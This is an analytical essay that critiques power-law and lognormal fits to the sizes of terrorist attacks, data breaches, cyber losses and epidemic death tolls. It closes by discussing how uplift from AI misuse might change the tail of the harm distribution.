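The journal's editors chose the paper for discussion at a statistics conference in Montreal (Paddock, 2013, *Editorial*). The journal published six comments with it, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several challenged the power law for the few dozen deadliest attacks, where it matters most.

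Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks, again leaving out 9/11. Their result depended almost entirely on the threshold they chose.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

With a threshold of 100 deaths, the tail is no longer heavy, and 9/11 becomes an outlier. Reich and Porter consider the higher threshold more cautious, because different processes may produce small attacks and catastrophic ones. They ask whether there are "really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11". They compare this to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the record but tropical storms produce most of the extremes.

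The question is fair, but 33 attacks are too few to support a near-zero probability either. The 90 per cent interval for ξ at that threshold runs from −0.45 to 0.25. Under the central estimate, the chance that any of 33 attacks kills 1,180 people is roughly 1 in 20,000. Yet the Global Terrorism Database lists a massacre of that size in Rwanda in April 1994. The RAND-MIPT data leave it out, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it was terrorism, but a model that all but rules it out is hard to trust. Leaving out 9/11 also matters more in this fit than in the original one, because it removes one attack in 34 instead of one in about a thousand.

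Mohler (2013) reached a similar result for explosives with a different method. He fitted one power law to attacks with up to 80 deaths and a steeper one to the 43 attacks above that, and the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing fell from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. He attributes the higher estimate to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which can lead the software to choose an x_min that fits mid-sized attacks well but the largest ones poorly. The evidence for his alternative is modest, because the two-piece curve fitted the data better than the single one with a p-value of 0.07, and he chose the break at 80 by eye.

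Mohler also worked out what the original power law implies for the worst attack in a record of this length. With a = 1.4 and 994 attacks, the worst one has a 5 per cent chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of killing more than about 37,000. He doubts that attackers with knives or guns could kill so many. If they can't, deaths from those weapons have an upper limit that the power law doesn't include.

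Schoenberg (2013) suggested the tapered Pareto, a curve that seismologists use for earthquakes, which follows a power law and then drops off exponentially. Under this curve 9/11 might be an outlier, but he didn't fit it to the data. He and Gill (2013) both doubted that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Gill argued that terrorism has had distinct eras, citing the decline of home-grown groups in western Europe, and noted that the databases omit attacks that the attackers called off or the authorities prevented.

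The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's code on simulated data for which the true probability was known. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true probability 90 per cent of the time. The intervals roughly met that standard in four of six set-ups, but contained the true probability only 64 and 71 per cent of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution, and the code tended to set x_min too low and estimate too heavy a tail. Reich and Porter suspected the same error in the terrorism fit.

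In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard preferred the simple power law because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism that could produce such attack sizes, and because flexible curves can overfit, especially when a higher x_min leaves fewer attacks to fit. They conceded that statisticians had no agreed way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes.

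The second reason is more convincing, because the mechanisms were in dispute. But neither reason gives much information about the range between 500 and 2,749 deaths, where the RAND-MIPT data contain no attacks. If we take every fit seriously, the chance could be anywhere from almost zero to more than one half.

### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also put 9/11 back into the record and forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size, anywhere in the world, between 2012 and 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, roughly the 2007 level, the chance was 46 per cent under the power law, 31 per cent under the stretched exponential and 19 per cent under the lognormal. At 400 attacks a year the three models gave between 4 and 12 per cent, and at 10,000 a year between 64 and 94 per cent. Mohler observed that uncertainty about the frequency of attacks therefore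 matters more here than the choice of tail model.

His own model of attack rates predicted between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade, which fits the middle scenario. White (2013) was more sceptical of any such extrapolation. Assassins killed three American presidents between 1865 and 1901, and White reckoned that a forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous forty years would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

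The Global Terrorism Database records an increase from roughly 8,500 attacks in 2012 to nearly 17,000 in 2014, about half of them deadly. No attack in the decade killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest, the Islamic State's massacre of captured Iraqi recruits near Tikrit in June 2014, killed more than 1,500, about three times as many as the Sinjar bombings.

This outcome is weak evidence about which tail is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gave a 54 per cent chance of a decade without a 9/11-sized attack and the lognormal gave 81 per cent, so the result favours the lognormal by 1.5 to 1. That would move someone who began with equal confidence in both to 60 per cent confidence in the lognormal. An attack of that size would have favoured the power law by 2.4 to 1, which is not decisive either. It would take more than seven decades in a row without such an attack to reach odds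 of 20 to 1 for the lognormal.

A quiet decade is stronger evidence when attacks are more frequent. At 10,000 attacks a year, it would favour the lognormal by about 6 to 1. The true rate was probably between the two scenarios, but the later counts use a broader definition, so it isn't safe to put them directly into a forecast built on the older database.

### Identities lost in data breaches

Cyber incidents resemble the most common forms of AI misuse much more than terrorism does, and their tails appear to be heavier. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States, and measured severity by the number of people whose personal information an organisation lost. The largest incident, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities.

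Above about 70,000 stolen identities, the sizes of the thefts followed a power law with exponent a = 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean unless sizes are capped. The total number of stolen identities then grows roughly as time to the power of 1.4, so doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7. The frequency of thefts rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of sizes hardly changed.

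Maillart and Sornette explained the exponent a by the sizes of the organisations that hold the data. Among universities and companies, the largest losses grew in proportion to the number of employees raised to the power of 1.3. A breach ten times as large therefore requires an organisation about six times as big, because 10^(1/1.3) is 5.9. Organisation sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law with an exponent of 1, so organisations six times as big are six times as rare. This implies that a should be about 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the 0.7 in the data. The calculation also suggests that once attackers are inside an organisation, taking many identities is hardly more difficult than taking a few. On this account, the tail depends less on the attackers' skill than on how much data their targets keep in one place.

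The test that supports the power law was limited. Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with the stretched exponential, which fitted no better above 70,000 identities, but they did not compare it with the lognormal. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted a lognormal to the sizes of breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation, and found that it described them well.

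The two results can be reconciled because Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of every size, whereas Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large ones. A curve that fits thousands of small breaches may still fit poorly for the few that account for most of the total. The choice of curve still matters for the average, because a lognormal always has a finite mean.

Edwards and colleagues also concluded that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade. A heavy-tailed process with no trend will still set new records occasionally, and each one looks like evidence that the problem is getting worse. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, reported instead that the tail was growing heavier, though with a maximum breach size of about 200 million identities.

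### Money lost in cyber incidents

Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no clear relationship between the number of records affected by a cyber event and the financial loss. They studied the commercial Advisen database, which Peters and colleagues also used, and found 4,667 events with a recorded loss above zero.

The mean loss was $16.8 million, about 160 times the median of $108,000. Nine in ten losses were smaller than the mean. The largest 0.5 per cent of losses, about 23 events, added up to about as much as all the others combined. Many of the recorded losses did not result from attacks. The largest category, with 1,916 events, covers the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information, and others cover lost equipment and faulty software.

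Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, went further and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. They applied the Hill estimator to 3,792 Advisen losses, separately for each incident type and industry, at many thresholds. The typical estimates of a were below 0.5.

That figure is probably too low. Many of the thresholds include losses well below the start of any plausible tail, which is also why Peters and colleagues got an a of 0.09. The losses are also less concentrated than a = 0.5 implies. Shevchenko and colleagues found that the top 0.5 per cent made up about half of the total, whereas with a = 0.5 they would typically make up more than nine tenths in a record this long.

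Their percentages also give rough estimates of a for larger losses. About 15 per cent of losses reached $2 million and 1.4 per cent exceeded $100 million, which implies that a is about 0.6 over that range. Only 0.17 per cent exceeded $1 billion, about an eighth of the share that exceeded $100 million, which implies that a is about 0.9 between those two thresholds. A lognormal would produce this rise in a, but so could chance, because only about eight losses exceeded $1 billion. The Advisen data therefore show a very heavy tail but leave open whether its mean is infinite.

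### Incidents with many victims

Insurers fear losses that hit many companies at once more than losses at a single company. One flaw in widely used software can harm thousands of companies, but there have been few such catastrophes. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to learn about them from smaller events of the same kind, which they call "cyber kittens". A cyber kitten harms at least two organisations but costs less than $1 billion in total.

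They used Google's Gemini model to identify insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that arose from a shared cause. This produced more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of those claims by hand and found four errors. They found none in another 300 claims that the model had labelled as isolated. The events included four known catastrophes: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike. A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike event, so this record also includes losses that didn't come from misuse.

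Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims who filed claims, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims in the data. They did not use insured losses because deductibles and policy limits cut off both ends of the range and many claims were still open. The sizes passed the power-law test with a p-value of 0.52 and gave a density exponent of 1.74, or a = 0.74. An event with ten times as many victims is therefore about 5.5 times rarer. The paper prints this step as 10^(−1.74), but the exponent should be −0.74. Its result, 0.183, is correct apart from rounding.

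A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted the data about as well as the pure power law. Across 10,000 bootstrap samples, the average log likelihood ratio slightly favoured both alternatives, but neither difference was close to significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They used each of the 10,000 fits to estimate how often to expect an event at least as large as MOVEit, the largest in their data, or some multiple of its size.

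| Size relative to MOVEit | Average time between events (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 |
| 250 | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 |

The headline estimate is that an event 100 times as large as MOVEit should occur about every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Since no waiting time can be negative, a minority of fits with very long waiting times must be raising the average. Applying a = 0.74 directly to the 4.2-year figure gives about 127 years. The average yearly chance across the fits must be at least 1 in 206, because averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the fits with the lowest risk. Reading "every 206 years" as a yearly chance of 1 in 206 therefore understates the risk that these fits imply.

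The last row does not match the others. If every fit is a pure power law, the average waiting time must grow at least as steeply between 250 and 1,000 times MOVEit as it did between 100 and 250, which would put the final figure above 1,600 years instead of 906.

The model predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but a catalogue of past catastrophes lists nine in the 28 years from 1998 that each caused losses of at least $10 billion, ten times MOVEit's. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the catalogue's losses occurred before 2005, and that victim numbers and losses correspond only loosely.

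The loose link between victims and losses also affects the exponent. Henderson and colleagues converted their result to money by valuing a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion and assuming that 100 times the victims would mean 100 times the loss, or $200 billion. That assumption looks rough, since CrowdStrike, which is also in their data, had fewer victims than MOVEit but cost $1.7 billion. If ten times as many victims brought only five times the loss, the exponent a for money would be 1.06 instead of 0.74, and the mean would be finite. If losses grew faster than the number of victims, the tail would be heavier than the paper reports.

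Henderson and colleagues regard a $200 billion loss as massive but bearable, and point out that two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more. They do not discuss the infinite average loss that a = 0.74 implies when victims and losses rise together. Losses ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the average yearly loss as the step before. The $200 billion event therefore contributes less to that average than larger ones do, and an insurer cannot calculate a finite average from this model without assuming a maximum loss.

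## Are the power-law claims sound, and does it matter?

Epidemics are the closest natural comparison for the gravest form of AI misuse, the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen. The best-known statistical study concludes that deaths per epidemic follow a power law with a tail so heavy that the mean would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit the death toll. A critic reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits the data equally well.

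### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 deaths and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, with 137.5 million deaths, makes up 39 per cent of all the deaths. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the influenza of 1918 and HIV/AIDS together make up 82 per cent.

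Cirillo and Taleb used a maximum-to-sum plot to check whether the mean is finite. The plot takes events in date order and, after each one, divides the largest so far by the total so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio eventually falls to zero, because even the largest event becomes a negligible share of the growing total. For epidemics, the ratio is 0.85 after the first ten events, 0.65 once the Black Death is included, and 0.39 after the last event. They took this as a sign that the mean is infinite.

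They also plotted the mean excess, the average amount by which events above a threshold u exceed it. Under an exponential distribution, the mean excess is the same at every threshold. Under a power law with a above 1, it rises in a straight line, as u/(a − 1), and the plot for epidemics does rise. But if a is 1 or less, as they believe, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, therefore objects that the plot estimates something that doesn't exist.

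Cirillo and Taleb's main estimate comes from a generalised Pareto fit to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. The fit gave ξ = 1.62, or a = 0.62, with a standard error of 0.52 on ξ. The 95 per cent interval for a therefore runs from about 0.38 to 1.67, which includes values above 1, where the mean is finite. They concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite, but they trust the plots.

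They then made 10,000 altered copies of the record, changing each death toll by up to 20 per cent. ξ stayed above 1 in every copy, and also when they left out between one and seven epidemics at random. These checks give only limited reassurance. The altered copies all contain the same 72 epidemics, so the spread in ξ, 0.10, leaves out most of the uncertainty that comes from having so few. A 20 per cent error is also small for such records, since their own table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza.

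### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb allow for the cap on deaths by stretching the scale before they fit the tail. If L is the smallest toll in the record, H is the world's population and x is the number of deaths, the stretched value is

z = L − H ln[(H − x)/(H − L)]

The transformation hardly changes death tolls far below H. With H at 7.7 billion, the Black Death's toll moves from 137.5 to 138.7 million. A toll of half of humanity becomes 5.3 billion, 99 per cent becomes 35 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. Because z has no upper limit, an unbounded power law can describe it without contradiction. Converting the fitted curve back to real deaths gives a finite average, called the shadow mean because it includes epidemics too rare to appear in the record.

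They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million, and 7 million for all epidemics, compared with 4.9 million. These shadow means appear to understate what their own model implies. Their fit to the 25 largest epidemics has a scale parameter of 1.17 million, which they then reduce to about 0.21 million so that the curve describes all 72. Only the reduced value reproduces the 20.1 million, which would make that figure the mean for all epidemics. With the original value, the same formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths.

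In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) criticises the stretching itself. Many other formulas would also send H to infinity, and nothing about epidemics favours this one. He kept the exponent at 0.62, set the world's population at 8 billion, and changed only the way the tail ends. (His first row differs from both figures above because he used a simpler power law.)

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths in epidemics above 200,000 |
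|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's formula | 26.5 million |
| Larger tolls counted as exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Sharp stop at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Exponential fall-off on a scale of 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| Exponential fall-off on a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Exponential fall-off on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Average in the record | 14.0 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives a higher mean than a sharp stop because it moves all the probability that the power law assigns to tolls above the world's population to tolls just below it. If those impossible tolls are simply counted as 8 billion, about 1 in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kills everyone, and this outcome contributes nearly 12 million deaths to the mean of 29.9 million.

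The lowest figure in the table is implausible, since the Black Death killed far more than 80 million people and the record's average is five times as high. But the data are not enough to choose among the first three endings. Their curves hardly differ below a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one above that. At the rate of one recorded epidemic per decade between 1485 and 2000, it would take about 35,000 years to have an even chance of seeing one that large. He concludes that any mean reflects the chosen model rather than the data, and that analysts should measure the risk differently.

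This argument depends on counting deaths in absolute numbers. As a share of the people then alive, the Black Death would correspond to 2.7 billion deaths today and the plague of Justinian to 2.2 billion, so on that scale the record extends past a billion. Corral doubts the conversion because the plague of Athens could infect only the population of Greece, not the world's, and because deaths need not grow in proportion to population. His doubts are reasonable, but absolute numbers are flawed too, since the medieval world had only about 400 million people and no epidemic then could have killed a billion.

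### A lognormal that passes the same tests

Corral first proposed a lognormal in a reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), and expanded on it in the longer paper on the distribution's tail. A lognormal truncated below 1,000 deaths fits all 72 epidemics well (p = 0.94), whereas a power law is acceptable only for the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths.

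Corral then drew ten artificial records of 72 epidemics each from the fitted lognormal and made Cirillo and Taleb's plots for them. The plots looked like those for the real epidemics. The maximum-to-sum ratio stayed well above zero, even though a lognormal has a finite mean, because with a tail this heavy the ratio falls very slowly. So with 72 events, a plot of the ratio can't show whether the mean is infinite.

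The apparent power law in the far tail could come from a lognormal distribution. In a likelihood-ratio test on the 21 epidemics above about 360,000 deaths, the lognormal fitted no better than the simpler power law, and it fitted better only when smaller epidemics were included. But every artificial lognormal record also had an apparent power-law tail, with 23 epidemics in it on average. The exponent also rises with the threshold, as it would under a lognormal. Corral found a = 0.34 above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest thresholds, where few epidemics remain.

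Corral also asked how many total deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. Recorded epidemics that reached that size killed about 20 million on average. The fitted lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law whose exponent a is below 1 gives infinity. Under the lognormal's fitted parameters, more than half of the 109 million comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. The lognormal therefore needs a cap too, because without one its finite mean is not much more usable than an infinite one.

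Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have answered Corral directly, but they did defend their work against the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues, who had said that studying only large epidemics was selection bias. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) replies that extreme value methods are designed to use large events, because those events determine the risk. This is a good answer to Ioannidis, but it doesn't show that the tail is a power law.

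They also took nine random selections of 30 epidemics and found similar exponents in each by fitting straight lines to log-log plots. That method is unreliable, and random selections from a lognormal record would also resemble one another. Their claim that the list probably includes most epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths is doubtful. Corral names ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people, and the list's only entry between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death.

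Taleb and colleagues' case for acting early is more persuasive, and it holds whether the final tolls follow a lognormal or a power law. An outbreak grows by multiplication, so stopping it takes little effort at first but soon takes a great deal. They argue that people who wait for better data will usually get them too late.

### What a mechanism can add

If two curves fit equally well, knowing how the harm arises might favour one of them. Stumpf and Porter, whom Holme (2019) quotes with approval in *Rare and everywhere*, wanted a power law to have a good statistical fit and a mechanism that explains it, but few reported power laws have both.

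Corral describes a mechanism that could produce a power law in epidemic death tolls. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average, and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and large tolls are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, an outbreak either fizzles early or grows without limit. The tolls follow a power law only when R is exactly 1, with a = 0.5. Few diseases would have an R of exactly 1 by chance, but a large outbreak provokes countermeasures that may push R down close to 1. Corral calls this model highly idealised. For instance, the exponent can be larger if a few people infect very many others.

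Taleb and colleagues derive a power law another way, from growth rates. Let r be the total growth of an epidemic on a logarithmic scale, so that deaths are proportional to e^r. If r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability that e^r is at least x equals the probability that r is at least ln x, which is x^(−λ). This is a power law with a = λ, so an ordinary distribution of growth produces a very heavy tail of deaths.

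But if r follows a normal distribution, the same step gives a lognormal. The argument explains well why the tail is heavy, but it leaves the choice between the two curves open until someone can measure how growth varies across epidemics.

### Strict and asymptotic power laws

Network scientists have had a similar dispute. Many had claimed that the number of links per node, such as connections per computer, follows a power law in most real networks. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets with a fitting procedure that Clauset had helped to develop. Only 4 per cent met their strictest standard, which also required the exponent *a* to be between 1 and 2, and 49 per cent showed no evidence of a power law even by their loosest standard. A lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of the data sets.

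Their critics replied that no real process produces a pure power law. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, therefore used a broader definition:

S(x) = ℓ(x) x^(−a)

Here ℓ(x) is any function that changes so slowly that ℓ(2x)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, as a logarithm does. The curve can depart from a power law at ordinary sizes as long as it approaches one in the limit. Under this definition, and with an admittedly arbitrary limit on the exponent, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined counted as power laws.

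Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no test on a finite record can confirm or refute that a distribution meets the broader definition, because it can have any shape at all up to some enormous size and still qualify. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tried to get round this problem by comparing networks with smaller samples of themselves, and found that many changed with size as a scale-free network should. Corral would like to do something similar for epidemics by comparing death tolls in regions of different sizes, but the historical lists don't record where each person died.

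Holme thinks network science can keep both definitions, one for finite networks and one for the idealised limit in which a network grows forever. The second is much less useful for harm, because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, and a power law that holds only in the limit describes events that cannot happen. A risk analyst needs a claim about a stated range, such as 200,000 to 100 million deaths, that can be tested against data.

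### Heaviness, shape and extrapolation

Much of the dispute conflates three questions that affect different decisions: whether the tail is heavy, whether it is exactly a power law, and whether the fitted curve holds beyond the largest event on record.

The tail of epidemic deaths is certainly heavy. If deaths followed an exponential distribution with the same mean as the historical record, the chance that a given epidemic would match the Black Death would be less than one in a trillion. Corral's lognormal and Cirillo and Taleb's power law are both heavy-tailed in the sense used here, although Corral reserves "fat-tailed" for power laws. A heavy tail, whether or not it follows a power law, is enough to justify planning for epidemics much worse than the recent average and rejecting comparisons that rank pandemics below falls or car accidents because pandemics killed fewer people last year.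 Holme approvingly quotes the principle that knowing whether a tail is heavy is "far more important than whether it can be fit using a power law".

The exact shape of the distribution matters less than one might expect from the debate about it, at least within the range of the data. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published fits, that an epidemic with a million deaths will reach larger totals.

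| Total deaths | Lognormal (Corral) | Generalised Pareto (Cirillo and Taleb) | Power law, a = 0.45 (Corral) | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 3.0 | 1 in 3.3 | 1 in 2.8 | 6 of 18 |
| 100 million | 1 in 13 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 8 | 1 of 18 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 82 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 22 | none |

A government deciding how many vaccine doses or hospital beds to prepare for an epidemic of 10 million deaths can ignore the dispute. Even at a billion deaths, Cirillo and Taleb's power law is closer to the lognormal than to the other power law. The choice of exponent and threshold can therefore matter more than the choice between a power law and a lognormal. Analysts sometimes choose a power law to be cautious, as Henderson and colleagues did for cyber catastrophes, but a power law with a poorly chosen exponent can be less cautious than a lognormal.

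Extrapolation matters when a decision depends on events larger than any on record. We need it, for example, to estimate average harm, which can change several-fold with the assumed cap, or to judge whether an epidemic could threaten human survival. Taleb and colleagues argue that tail exponents can be extrapolated because they are stable even when averages are not. This is hard to accept for epidemics, because the exponent changes so much with the threshold.

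Cosma Shalizi, who developed the fitting procedure with Clauset and Newman, objected to such extrapolation in a blog post, *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). The three had tested 24 supposed power laws. They could reject seven, and they could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24. Forest fires, solar flares and earthquakes fitted a power law only with an exponential cut-off, which makes the largest disasters far less likely. The evidence for wars was inconclusive. Shalizi concluded that extending these curves to events that kill most of humanity has no real empirical support.

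The evidence for a catastrophe is weak, but that doesn't mean one can't happen. The 9/11 fits had the same difficulty, with estimates ranging from almost zero to more than one half. Anyone who needs a probability for a billion deaths has to argue from how a disease could spread and what would stop it, and should present the result as a model's output rather than as a fact about past epidemics.

### Are natural epidemics a fair comparison?

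Natural epidemics are a reasonable comparison only for contagious agents. Once a contagious disease has taken hold, it spreads from person to person in much the same way whether or not someone released it on purpose, and this multiplication makes the tail heavy. A poison, or a pathogen that doesn't pass between people, harms only those the release reaches, as in the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, so the terrorism record is a better guide to such attacks.

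Deliberate releases could still have a different tail, because people would choose the agent. In Corral's model, the tail for natural epidemics is an average over diseases with different values of R, weighted by how often each occurs. An attacker who could choose well would change those weights, and could also choose the place and time. A larger share of outbreaks might then be severe, and the exponent might change too.

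Attackers also fail, and a failed attempt may harm nobody. The list of 72 epidemics includes only those that killed more than 1,000 people, so it gives some indication of how large an established epidemic can become, but not of how often a deliberate attempt would get that far. An estimate that took both frequency and severity from natural epidemics would get the frequency wrong, perhaps badly.

Health authorities can isolate patients, trace contacts and restrict travel whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. But unlike a natural pathogen, an attacker can watch the response, look for weaknesses and plan another release. Investigators can also arrest an attacker before that second release. The historical record covers neither possibility, so it can't show which would matter more.

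Even for natural epidemics, the old record may be a poor guide to the present. Corral expects containment to work better now than in medieval times, in which case the old death tolls would overstate today's risk. Taleb and colleagues argue that global travel has made large pandemics more likely than the historical intervals between them suggest. Both effects are plausible, and we can't separate them using a list that combines epidemics from 25 centuries.

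The comparison therefore supports treating deliberate epidemics as heavy-tailed, but not using a = 0.62, or any other single exponent, for them. The terrorism record can't provide a better exponent, because one attack accounts for nearly all the casualties from chemical and biological weapons. A sound estimate would use a range of exponents and caps, with a clear note that they come from natural epidemics and not from misuse.

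## How could AI uplift change the tail?

Anyone who estimates harm from AI misuse using an exponent from terrorism, data breaches or epidemics has to decide how AI would change the distribution of harm. AI could increase the number of harmful events, make every event larger by the same factor, make the tail heavier by lowering the exponent a, or raise the maximum harm from a single event. Most of the evidence so far concerns the number of events. A lower exponent would matter more for the largest events than an increase in the number of events would, and it would be much harder to detect.

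### Four changes to the same curve

Suppose attacks that kill at least ten people follow a power law with x_min = 10 and a = 1.4, close to the tail that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism. About 1 in 2,600 of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people, the death toll of the 9/11 attack in New York, and about 1 in 400,000 kills at least 100,000. The table shows how many times more often attacks of each size would occur after each change.

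| Change | 100 deaths or more | 1,000 or more | 2,749 or more | 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every attack twice as deadly | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| a falls from 1.4 to 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Cap rises from 10,000 deaths to 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible before, 1 in 400,000 attacks after |

AI can increase the number of attacks by encouraging more people to try or by helping more of them succeed. Either way, the frequency of attacks of every size rises by the same factor.

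If every attack becomes twice as deadly, one that would have killed 1,375 people now kills 2,750. Attacks of half a given size are 2^1.4, or 2.6, times as common, so the rate of attacks above any given size in the tail rises 2.6-fold. An analyst who saw only the tail couldn't distinguish this from a 2.6-fold increase in the number of attacks. Doubling every death toll raises the rate less when the tail is heavier. With a = 0.74, the rate rises only 1.7-fold, less than if the number of attacks doubled.

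With the number of attacks that kill at least ten people held fixed, as in the table, a lower exponent makes larger attacks more frequent, and the effect grows with the death toll. Lowering a to 1.2 has less effect than doubling the number of attacks for tolls below about 320 deaths, and more effect for higher tolls. The average toll rises from 35 to 60 deaths, which is less than double, so someone who looked only at the average would think lowering the exponent was the milder change. However, attacks with at least 100,000 deaths become 6.3 times as frequent.

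Raising the cap on deaths per attack does not affect attacks below the old cap, so the record will not show the change until an attack exceeds the old cap. The effect on the average toll depends on the exponent, a. Raising the cap from 10,000 deaths to 1 million adds 4 per cent to the average when a = 1.4, but multiplies it by 3.6 when a = 0.74.

The way events are counted can affect which of these changes an analyst sees. Suppose AI lets a fraudster hold a thousand conversations at once instead of ten. If each victim counts as an event, there are a hundred times as many events. If each fraud campaign counts as an event, the number of events stays the same, but each is a hundred times as large.

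### Planning time and detection

The exponent will change only if AI affects whatever produces the power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed a simple model of terrorism in which the tail results from competition between planning and detection. The longer attackers plan, the more people they could kill, and the potential death toll grows faster as the plan develops. But the authorities may arrest or kill the plotters at any stage, or the plotters may give up.

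Let t be the planning time, and suppose the potential death toll grows as x = x_min e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Suppose also that a plot survives undetected until time t with probability e^(−dt), where d is the detection rate. Reaching a toll of x takes a planning time of ln(x/x_min)/g, and the chance of surviving that long is

S(x) = e^(−d ln(x/x_min)/g) = (x/x_min)^(−d/g)

This is a power law with a = d/g. The tail is heavier when plots grow faster or when the authorities detect them more slowly.

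The formula printed in the paper swaps the two rates. It gives a density exponent of 1 − κ/λ, where κ is the growth rate and λ is minus the detection rate, so a would equal g/d instead of d/g. That can't be right, because faster growth would then make huge attacks rarer. The paper's verbal argument fits the corrected version, since Clauset, Young and Gleditsch expected governments to keep a slight advantage over terrorists, which would put d slightly above g and a slightly above 1.

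The derivation also assumes that attackers would choose long plans as often as short ones if nobody ever caught them. If they instead lose patience and strike at a constant rate r, the exponent becomes (d + r)/g and the tail is lighter.

As an invented example, suppose a plot's potential toll doubles every seven months and half of the surviving plots fail every five months. The ratio a is then 7/5 = 1.4. A plot that starts at ten deaths needs about eight doublings, or nearly five years, to reach the scale of 9/11, and only 1 in 2,600 plots survives that long. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch date the start of planning for 9/11 to 1996. They contrast it with the attempted bombings in London on 21 July 2005, which seem to have been a hurried imitation of the attacks two weeks earlier and in which none of the four main charges exploded.

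If AI shortened the doubling time from seven months to six, a would fall from 1.4 to 6/5, or 1.2, and 9/11-sized attacks would become about three times as frequent. Defenders could offset this by stopping half the plots every 4.3 months instead of every five, which would return a to 1.4. Slower detection could also lower a to 1.2, even with the doubling time still at seven months, if it took 5.8 months instead of five for half the plots to fail.

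AI could plausibly affect both rates. It could raise g by doing research or writing software that would otherwise take the attackers months, and lower d by replacing accomplices and outside experts, any of whom might inform the police. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly observe that AI offers adaptable guidance, as a human adviser would, but lets the attacker work alone.

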